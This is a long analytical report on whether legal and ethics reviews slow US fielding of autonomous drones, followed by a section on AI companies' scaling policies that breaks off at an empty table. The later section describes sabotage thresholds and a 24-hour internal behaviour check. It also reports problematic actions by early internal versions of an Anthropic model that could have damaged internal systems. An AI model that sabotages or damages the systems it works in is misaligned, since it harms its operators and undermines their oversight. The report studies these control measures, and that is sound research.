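Immature technology, late budgets, slow production and unfinished software have all delayed American weapons and drones, and these causes are much better documented than any delay from an ethics or legal review. Replicator, the Pentagon's drone initiative, missed its target, and none of the published accounts discussed here blames Directive 3000.09 or a weapons legal review. But nobody has published how long those reviews usually take, so they can't be ranked properly against the other causes. The reviews probably matter most for cheap drones whose software must change every few weeks.

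### How long American weapons take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of them. In the main group of 75 large programmes, 43 had delivered the weapon to some units that could operate and maintain it. These took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, and another 17 expected to take 149 months. The rest had a classified date or none. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed tests and other milestones without changing their delivery dates.

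Programme officials told GAO that immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results had caused delays, "among other reasons". Those other reasons could include slow legal or ethics reviews, but GAO mainly criticises engineering and planning. It faults the Pentagon for fixing a weapon's requirements years in advance and then building to them even if the threat has changed.

Programmes that should finish within five years can take a faster route, but it has similar problems. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on immature technologies, which roughly means that nobody had yet shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.

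These figures are a poor guide to small drones. GAO's list includes a few uncrewed systems, such as the MQ-25 refuelling aircraft and the Orca undersea vehicle, but most of the money goes to submarines, ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is more relevant, because it covers the Navy's uncrewed vessels and related technology. GAO found that senior leaders and their priorities kept changing. Separate parts of the Navy set requirements and budgets for ships, submarines and aircraft. Robotic systems had to compete with those larger programmes for money, which left little to develop or field them. Navy officials said nobody had formally defined who was responsible for what, which caused inefficiency and confusion. The Navy published a plan in 2021 to fix some of this, but by March 2025 it had not carried out the changes to its development process.

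GAO's public summary of these problems does not mention ethics or legal review, but it condenses a classified report and does not list everything auditors heard.

### Replicator's two years

Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks announced on 28 August 2023, was meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops with large numbers of "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose. The target was to field "multiple thousands" by August 2025 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the work.

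Sceptics doubted the timetable from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes the military analyst Bill Greenwalt, who told a House committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of such speed except in very limited circumstances.

Replicator's early approvals went faster than usual. Confirming a military need and choosing systems to meet it normally takes one to two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of Replicator by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman. Their team did both between late September and December 2023 by running the steps in parallel. For instance, officials confirmed the requirement together on a secure call instead of sending a memo from office to office for weeks. The first drones reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the announcement.

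Money for Replicator was harder to get. The Pentagon had already submitted its 2024 budget request when Hicks announced the programme, and Congress passed that budget six months late. Congress never passed a regular defence budget for 2025, which largely froze spending at existing levels and for existing purposes. Replicator was supposed to cost about $1 billion over two years, and in early 2024 the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other accounts. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), based on 29 interviews with officials, companies and other experts, reports that a transfer of this size needed agreement from the leaders of four congressional committees, and that DIU had to spend far more time on Congress than it had planned.

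The Army, Navy and Air Force also resisted once they learned that they would pay for much of Replicator, and Haley and colleagues describe this as the biggest obstacle DIU faced. Beyond the purchase itself, the services had to train operators, arrange maintenance and work out how units would use the drones, and they started late because the announcement had surprised them. Hicks had deliberately kept the plan quiet so that nobody could water it down first, which probably saved time at the beginning but caused delays later.

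The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline, according to current and former officials cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). One of them, T. S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator at DIU until earlier that summer, said thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line" when he left. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025).

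The people who ran Replicator are more positive about it. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen thought the goal was on track when he left. Hicks and Sherman say it was on track when they left the Pentagon in January 2025. They do not know whether Replicator met its deadline, and suggest that it may have reached the target since. They have an interest in giving a favourable account, but Allen's remark about the assembly line fits a programme that was late rather than one that had collapsed.

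Asia Times, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, blames delays on unreliable hardware, slow or costly production and software that failed to coordinate drones from different manufacturers. Defense One (2026) gives a similar list and adds that the drones were hard to connect to existing command systems, and that many of the systems the Pentagon considered were unfinished or purely conceptual. The lists are so similar that they may draw on the same reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

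Sixteen months into Replicator, many officials working on it outside the Pentagon thought it mainly needed to be bigger, with more money and more weapons on order, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. By the summer of 2025, thousands of drones were on contract but not yet built, so orders were probably no longer the main limit. Ordering earlier might have let the factories expand sooner, though.

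### Did a review hold Replicator up?

None of these accounts names the directive or a legal review as a cause of delay. The Congressional Research Service mentions the directive only when it asks whether Replicator would be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and international commitments. Haley and colleagues discuss "legal risk", but they mean lawsuits from companies that lose out on contracts, not the law of war.

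This is meaningful evidence, because Hicks and Sherman complain at length about Congress, late budgets and the Pentagon's own bureaucracy, and could have mentioned the senior review if it had delayed them by months. But Hicks had signed the revised directive herself, and the Pentagon checked the article before publication. Haley and colleagues deliberately left the wider risks of autonomous weapons out of their study, so they may never have asked about the reviews.

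Replicator was also unusually easy to review, because DIU looked for mature products. The Army was already using the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, so military lawyers had presumably cleared it. Two of the other drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100, were on a DIU list of drones cleared for Pentagon use. Any weapon whose operator picked the targets would have been exempt from the senior review.

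If a Replicator weapon did need that review, its sponsors were well placed to get it approved. Hicks ran the initiative with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, and she could waive the review herself. Michael Horowitz, who was then in charge of the directive, helped plan the initiative. A small company with a new drone that selects its own targets would have none of these advantages. So Replicator is good evidence that a drone programme can run late for reasons other than review, but weak evidence about how long a new autonomous weapon would wait for approval.

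Public Citizen, an advocacy group, complained that Replicator had too few administrative hurdles and lower testing thresholds for new weapons. If the group was right, excessive review is even less likely to explain why Replicator missed its target.

### Testing and software security

Testing, software security checks, and ethics and legal reviews serve different purposes, though critics of Pentagon bureaucracy often lump them together, understandably, since a programme manager has to get through all of them. Operational testers find out whether a weapon works under realistic conditions with the troops who will use it. Security officials decide whether software is safe enough from hackers to run on military networks, and grant an "authority to operate" if it is. Neither group decides whether the weapon is lawful or under enough human control.

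Lawyers and senior officials rely on test results, so a drone that fails its tests may wait months for a legal opinion. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a delay caused by the lawyers.

People often blame testing for delays caused by defects in the weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that weapons programmes have said problems discovered in testing contributed to their delays. Suppose testers find that a drone loses its way in one flight out of five, and engineers need eight months to fix the fault. Without the test, the drone would have arrived eight months earlier, but with the fault.

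Testing can also delay a weapon that works, if testers join the project late or have nowhere suitable to test it. GAO wants the Pentagon to involve testers from the start and to test repeatedly as a design develops, but the Pentagon's rules for most large programmes do not yet require this. Haley and colleagues found that a shortage of places to test strained Replicator's timetable. The military built most of its ranges for crewed aircraft and vehicles. Many are in national airspace, where flights need close coordination with the aviation regulator, and restrictions on jamming make it hard to test how a drone performs without radio or GPS. These limits are a particular problem for autonomous drones, which the military wants partly because they could keep working when an enemy jams them.

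Software security causes delays that continue after the drones arrive. The Pentagon requires cybersecurity tests in all its acquisition programmes, including tests in which specialists attack the system as an enemy would. Hicks and Sherman say that, before Replicator, the department had begun to loosen its restrictions on authority to operate as part of an effort to remove more than 40 barriers to innovation. Even so, Haley and colleagues report that security rules and limited bandwidth prevented remote updates to Replicator drones, so the manufacturers' technicians had to travel to the drones, which could be in remote or sensitive locations.

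Abolishing the senior review or weapons legal reviews would not remove these delays, because the drones would still need testing and their software would still need protection from hackers.

### What is known about durations

The table compares the published durations. They can't be added to get a total because some steps overlap, and a review that runs alongside other work may add no delay.

| Step | Published duration | What is missing |
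|---|---|---|
| Approving requirements | Up to two years normally; about three months for Replicator's first systems, including their selection | How typical the slowest cases are |
| Budgeting | A two-year cycle normally; the 2024 budget was six months late | How many deliveries the late budget held up |
| Contracting | Two to three months at DIU, rising to an average of more than six in the 2023 fiscal year | A comparable figure for ordinary Pentagon contracts |
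| Production | Nine months from Replicator's announcement to its first delivery; thousands of drones still unbuilt shortly before the two-year deadline | Time in the factory alone |
| Operational testing | No general figure | Time spent testing, waiting for a range and fixing faults, counted separately |
| Security authorisation | No general figure | Time for a new system and for an update |
| Weapons legal review | No average; in Britain it can last as long as the weapon's development | How long other work waits for the lawyers |
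| Senior review | None | Everything, including whether anyone has completed one |
| Whole programme | 132 months on average for 43 large programmes | A comparable average for small drones |

Published figures show that requirements, budgets and contracts can take months or years, but they don't show how long the senior review takes, which could be three weeks or a year. The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the dates when each weapon entered and left each step, without naming the weapon.

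### When a review could matter most

Like a legal review of a software update, the senior review would matter most when everything else moves quickly. A six-month review that held up all other work would take up less than 5% of an 11-year programme but a quarter of the two years Hicks allowed for Replicator.

Haley and colleagues cite observers of the war in Ukraine who found that new Russian jamming techniques and other countermeasures could make a drone obsolete in as little as three months. Troops who wait two weeks for a legal opinion on an update lose a sixth of its value if it is useful for twelve weeks, and half if the enemy adapts in four.

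Extra approvals can also do damage even when each one is quick. Hicks and Sherman describe a system in which many offices could block a programme but none could guarantee its success. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a drone needs ten approvals and each office independently has a 5% chance of objecting. The drone then has about a 60% chance of getting through without an objection, and adding the three signatures of one senior review would cut that to about 51%. In reality the chances are not independent, and an objection may lead only to a small change, but a programme manager could reasonably prefer a design that avoids those three signatures.

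The evidence that worries about ethics slow people down is weak. Haley and colleagues say that pressure to avoid "programmatic, ethical, or political missteps" often leads programme offices to put compliance ahead of speed. This supports the idea, but they don't separate ethical worries from the fear of wasting money or embarrassing a superior. The two Army lawyers who warned about slow reviews of updates also gave no example.

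Routine updates also shouldn't need a new senior review or, under Army rules, a new legal review. But the security restrictions on Replicator's drones stopped engineers from sending any update remotely. For a drone that needs new software every few weeks, security is a better documented cause of delay than these reviews. A faster legal review would not help much if a technician still had to travel to install the update.

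## Does fielding speed up where reviews are weak or cut back?

No public figures show that American forces have received autonomous weapons faster since 2025, when the Pentagon began cutting back some of the offices that check them. Most of the changes are recent. They also coincided with a war against Iran, larger budgets and a reorganisation of drone programmes, so it would be hard to attribute a rise in deliveries to lighter review. Ukraine and Israel have adopted military AI and drones quickly, but both were fighting wars at the time.

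### Fewer testers and different lawyers

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the realistic trials that show whether a weapon works. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office had 173 programmes to oversee in 2025, and GAO reported in June 2026 that it had lost many of the civilian officers who assess individual weapons. Those who remained told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

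These cuts could speed up fielding or slow it down. An overstretched office may miss a fault that would have delayed a weapon. But if a programme needs the office's agreement before a test, fewer staff can mean a longer wait. For example, if thirty officers shared the 173 programmes instead of sixty, each would have nearly six programmes instead of about three, and some programmes would have to queue. GAO found some evidence for both effects, since the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity.

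The officers were more worried about quality than speed. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, and that the services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. The officials in the senior review could approve a weapon just as quickly with a limited test record, but their approval would give less assurance about the weapon.

Hegseth had already dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The dismissals may well have made other military lawyers more reluctant to object to a weapon, but they probably could not have sped up fielding much, because there were hardly any known refusals before them. No published legal review shows that a weapon was approved that the previous lawyers would have rejected.

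### The directive that has not appeared

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its line "speed wins" and his argument that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI (AI that does not reliably do what people intend). They contrast this with a recent law on security standards for military AI, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks.

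NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI. The White House gave no example of a system that this bureaucracy had delayed. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for a new version of Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September.

The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the senior review. The new directive has to fit a general policy that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. An official could cite the first aim to abolish one of the two senior approvals, or the second to keep both. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned about the update because he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

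No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but it published both earlier versions, and programme offices would need to see a new one to follow it. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 rules still apply, so nobody can yet test the effect of the change most likely to speed up the approval of autonomous weapons. In the meantime, the order might delay some weapons, because a service that expects a looser rule has a reason to wait for it.

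The timetable for general AI models is clearer. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 120 days, until early October 2026, to update its purchasing so that it could bring in the most advanced models rapidly. Congress had separately ordered a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, but it isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Models bought under the faster rules could therefore be in use for more than a year before anyone assesses them under the framework. An assessment that late could lead the Pentagon to withdraw a model, but it couldn't delay the model's arrival.

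### Did American forces get autonomous systems sooner?

The available evidence suggests that weapons fielding has not clearly sped up. Replicator missed its target three months after the cuts to the testing office, and in 2026 GAO still expected delivery times for large programmes to rise. Neither is a good test of the cuts' effect, because Replicator's main problems had started earlier and most of the large programmes began long before 2025.

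The military has fielded software much faster. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The military's most dramatic use of AI was therefore in targeting software, which the senior review does not cover.

This fits the idea that reviews slow deployment, but there are simpler explanations. A software company can supply thousands of users without building a factory, and the people who use its product still decide whether to attack. The gap in the directive is also older than the cuts, so the cuts can't have caused the difference.

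The speed may have caused harm. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the mistake. A review of the targeting software could have examined how it handled old records, but if the error was already in the database, catching it would have required a different check.

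The Iran war also makes it harder to compare the United States before and after 2025, because commanders at war usually want new weapons sooner and accept more risk to get them, whatever happens to the reviews. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee was describing a war "with no end in sight".

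### A ten-day limit for lawyers

Counter-drone weapons provide a better test, because Hegseth set time limits for approving them. He signed the guidance setting those limits on 28 September 2026, after a series of drone incursions over American bases. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists four barriers the guidance is meant to reduce.

| Barrier | What Hegseth ordered |
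|---|---|
| Authority to operate on military networks | One process for the whole department, to cut approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks |
| Radio spectrum | A review of how units request frequencies, with recommendations for faster approval |
| Weapons safety | No repeat review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk |
| Legal review | A decision generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, with completed reviews shared across the department |

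The guidance is some of the best evidence that the Pentagon's own leaders think legal reviews delay weapons. In 2017 the department said it had no fast track for these reviews, and it now has one for counter-drone weapons. But the guidance gives a current duration, "months", only for network approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, cites spectrum delays and safety reviews as examples of the bottlenecks. Legal reviews may therefore have caused a small part of the delay.

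The ten-day limit also starts only when the lawyers have the information they need. If a manufacturer takes four months to supply its test data, the weapon is still delayed by four months, and the new limit affects only the last week or two.

The guidance probably changes reviewers' incentives more than their timetable. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body responsible for getting counter-drone weapons into use. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Defense Secretary's office. Vincent reports that Hegseth, in a corrected version dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts don't mention a similar record for officials who approve a weapon too quickly. Reviewers therefore have more to explain when they delay or refuse a request than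 when they approve one carelessly, though they can also give conditional or temporary approvals, which may let them avoid outright approval or refusal.

The November version also removed a line about a "fielding review" that a deputy general counsel was to help coordinate, and it sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. They may only reflect uncertainty about the organisation chart, since the new version removed other references to the same post.

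It is too early to know whether any of this has worked. Even if it does, we will learn little about the senior review, because many counter-drone weapons are exempt from it. But the written denials could be very useful, because they should record who refused what, when and why. That information is missing for almost every other kind of weapon. The Pentagon has not said it will publish the denials.

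### More money and a new command

If American forces receive many more autonomous drones in 2027, the simplest explanation will probably be that the Pentagon bought more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the Pentagon's regular request, spread across several areas, including drones and counter-drone technology. The committee complains about limited industrial capacity and the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

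Steady funding may matter as much as the total. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, recommends moving nearly $69 billion from one-time money into the regular budget to make funding more predictable. A drone maker is more likely to build a second production line if it expects orders to continue. This money could not explain faster deliveries before late 2026, because it was still a recommendation for a fiscal year that had only just begun.

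Hegseth has also been reorganising the programmes. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes how, in mid-2026, he created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants it to link operators with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

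The command barely exists so far. A memo of 30 November gave the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president a nominee to lead it, and set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon needs legislation to create the command fully. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

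The reorganisation could shorten delays without changing any ethics or legal review. A command with its own budget and staff could plan for training and maintenance from the start, which the services had no chance to do for Replicator. But the reorganisation could also make testing a weaker check. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Senate's defence bill would give the command some authority over testing and limited authority to buy, so the organisation under the most pressure to field drones would help judge whether they work.

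The number of drones delivered is a poor measure of whether lighter review sped up fielding, because it also depends on the budget. Suppose deliveries rise from 5,000 to 15,000 a year after the budget triples and the Pentagon drops an approval. The extra money would be enough to explain the whole increase. The time between a finished test report and permission to field the weapon would be a much better measure, because the budget affects it less.

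### Congress tries to fix the review in law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the opposite direction from the White House by approving a draft of the annual defence act that would write the senior review into law. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress could remove a review required by law. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee had not tried to regulate this area before.

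The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch and create a central record of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently treats the review and rapid adoption as compatible.

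It largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which could cover more than the current directive. The text from Senator Coons's office (2026) covers AI capabilities that support autonomous weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and would have the Pentagon categorise both by the level of human judgment they require. Depending on the final wording, the wider coverage could bring some targeting software under review for the first time.

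The draft law might cause delay in a less obvious way, by making the operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress adds the duty without restoring the staff, weapons could be delayed because there are too few testers, and critics would probably blame the new law.

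The committee's text appears not to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to take up the bill, but needed 60 votes to do so (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it because of the Iran war, not the rules on autonomy. The House narrowly passed its own version eight days later. By mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, and POGO (2026), a federal government watchdog, noted that the Senate could use the committee's bill in those negotiations without a floor vote. The rules on autonomy could therefore still become law, but the bill containing them is stalled.

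### Ukraine approves drones quickly

In Ukraine, the defence ministry must "codify" a new drone before the armed forces can buy it through the usual channels, which involves checking its documents and test results and giving it a stock number. The ministry has simplified the process since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukrainian officials say approvals now take weeks instead of many months. Units also get drones from volunteers and modify them in their own workshops. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, but little is public about how it carries them out.

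By early 2025, Ukraine was not yet using large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets, though it should have been among the first countries to do so if approvals were the main obstacle to autonomy. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found partial but not full autonomy on the battlefield. The most useful function was guidance for the last part of the flight, after an operator had chosen the target. Bondar reported that it raised the share of drones hitting their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because jamming mattered less at that stage.

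Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, followed a similar pattern. Just Security reports that the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by themselves. But operators selected the final target groups. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drones would probably have counted as semi-autonomous and needed no senior review.

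Quick approval seems to have helped Ukraine field many drones and update them often, but it did not remove the other limits on autonomy. A cheap drone carries a small camera and little computing power. Both armies use some of the same vehicles, which makes it hard for software to tell friend from enemy, and a commander whose own trucks are nearby has good reason to want a person to check targets. Automated guidance for the last few hundred metres also solves much of the jamming problem while leaving the choice of target to the operator.

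Russia may have gone further. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, in February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, and outsiders can rarely confirm how a drone chose its target. Similarly, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer denied it. If the claim about the V2U is right, weaker legal scrutiny could be one reason Russia deployed such a weapon first, but so could heavier jamming or a greater tolerance for hitting the wrong target.

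### Israel's Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli software that marks suspected militants, is the best-documented case of a very quick approval. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that the army authorised sweeping use of the system's lists about two weeks into the Gaza war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. If the 10% error rate held throughout, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake.

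According to the officers, people still approved each target, but some spent only about 20 seconds on it, mainly confirming that the target was a man. A check that short could hardly have slowed anything down or caught many errors.

The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it complies with international law and the army's own rules.

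In both accounts a person was formally involved, but the accounts differ on how much that person did. Neither shows what lawyers did before the army adopted Lavender. No public record of a legal review is known, and the army may not have thought one was necessary if it regarded the system as a database.

The army's sample check is an example of approval under pressure, producing an error rate and a decision within days. Reviewers with more time might have asked whether one error in ten was acceptable for this purpose, or whether accuracy would fall as the army extended the list to more junior people. The decision might have been the same, though, because the commanders who accepted the error rate would still have been in charge.

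### Why wartime is a poor comparison

War changes almost everything else that affects how fast weapons are fielded. In peacetime a six-month delay to a drone costs money, but in Ukraine soldiers may die for lack of it. Officials will therefore approve weapons they would have sent back in peacetime, even if the written rules stay the same. Some countries also have a fast track for urgent legal reviews, so even a country with strict rules might field drones quickly if it were invaded.

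Combat also replaces much ordinary testing in Ukraine. A Ukrainian manufacturer can learn within days whether a new version survives Russian jamming, while an American company may wait for a range where jamming is allowed. Ukraine also constantly needs to replace drones that wear out or crash, which keeps its factories busy. A country that copied Ukraine's approval process without being at war would not gain these advantages.

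Another reason Israel is a poor comparison is that Lavender was software. An existing intelligence service could use it with data it already held, and it needed no production line or new munition. How quickly it was fielded is therefore weak evidence of how long an autonomous weapon would take.

A fairer comparison would be between two countries at peace that bought the same drone at about the same time, only one of which required a legal review. Researchers could then estimate how much time the review added by comparing the dates on which each country signed the contract, received the drones and allowed troops to use them. No such comparison appears to have been published, although allied countries often buy the same weapons.

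## Have AI companies' scaling policies delayed or changed a release?

Scaling policies have led companies to add safeguards to several AI models, but no policy is publicly known to have permanently stopped a model. Some of the best-known delays had other causes. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in 2026 because of a danger its policy had no threshold for, and the US government later forced two of the company's models offline.

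AI companies publish more about these decisions than armed forces do. A major release usually comes with a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found. But the company writes the card itself, and outsiders rarely learn when the model would otherwise have been ready.

### How a test result becomes a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with the capability thresholds, add safeguards if the model has crossed one, and ask senior people to approve the release.

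The companies watch for different dangers. Anthropic has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems in positions of trust, and the automation of research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI research. Anthropic is the only one of the three without a threshold for cyberattacks.

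Anthropic's biology tests show how a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test how much Claude Mythos Preview could help someone plan a catastrophic attack. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could supply. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model can help novices with known weapons. For new weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic kept its safeguards against known weapons and, after other tests, concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons.

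Google sets an alert level below each of its critical thresholds so that staff have some warning before a model crosses one. It tests a new model before the first outside release, but fully tests later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety reasoning. It may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers.

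The safeguards are meant to prevent both misuse by users and theft of the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and protects the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. For a model past a critical threshold, Google's staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Insiders make the final decision at each company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, and must approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of its internal safety group. Google leaves the decision to an unidentified "appropriate governance function".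 An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this part of the policy as thin and notes that Google still relies on its own judgement.

Google's reviewers may also consider whether a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. If one does, they can conclude that Google's release would add little risk. A weakly protected release by one company could therefore make it easier for another to approve its own.

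Outsiders cannot block a release under any of these policies, though they can criticise it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies. It must commission a full external review of a risk report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past its AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic can release a model without waiting for them.

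Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a model past that same AI-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Anthropic can also pause at other times, but it has not committed to doing so.

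### Thresholds for autonomy

All three policies have thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Companies worry that such a model could help develop its successors faster than people can check them.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if the overall rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. The rate has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold gain, which would normally take two years.

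The second test can miss a large contribution from AI. Suppose human researchers are running out of ideas and would make only half their usual progress on their own, but AI brings the total back to normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress has not accelerated.

Google has two similar levels. A model reaches the lower level if Google has used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and it reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement roughly means that a model gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical level means that a model can fully automate AI research.

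Companies find it hard to tell how close a model is to a threshold. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. The company turned to performance trends, which are noisy, and staff reports, which are subjective. Progress had risen above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to something other than AI doing research. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

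Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the AI-research threshold then in force. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for all its models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The threshold led to extra analysis but no known delay.

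No published case shows a company holding back a model because it had crossed an AI-research threshold. The closest case involved an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it had staff check a model's behaviour for 24 hours before most employees could use it. The model passed and became available inside the company on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions, so the 24-hour check was evidently not long enough to find every problem.

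Anthropic also deliberately made Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, less useful for building advanced language models, according to a passage of its *System Card* quoted on the forum Hacker News. The company said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development. The limits also hindered anyone using Claude to build a competing product, which the company's terms already prohibited, so safety and commercial interest both favored them. Users would not be able to see when the limits applied. Two days after the launch, Anthropic described these limits as the "initial version" of the safeguards in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), which suggests that it had already changed them.

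Some other thresholds also involve autonomy. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, which reached this level in September 2026, is the clearest case of an autonomous ability triggering extra safeguards under a scaling policy.

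### The main cases

| Effect | Model | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
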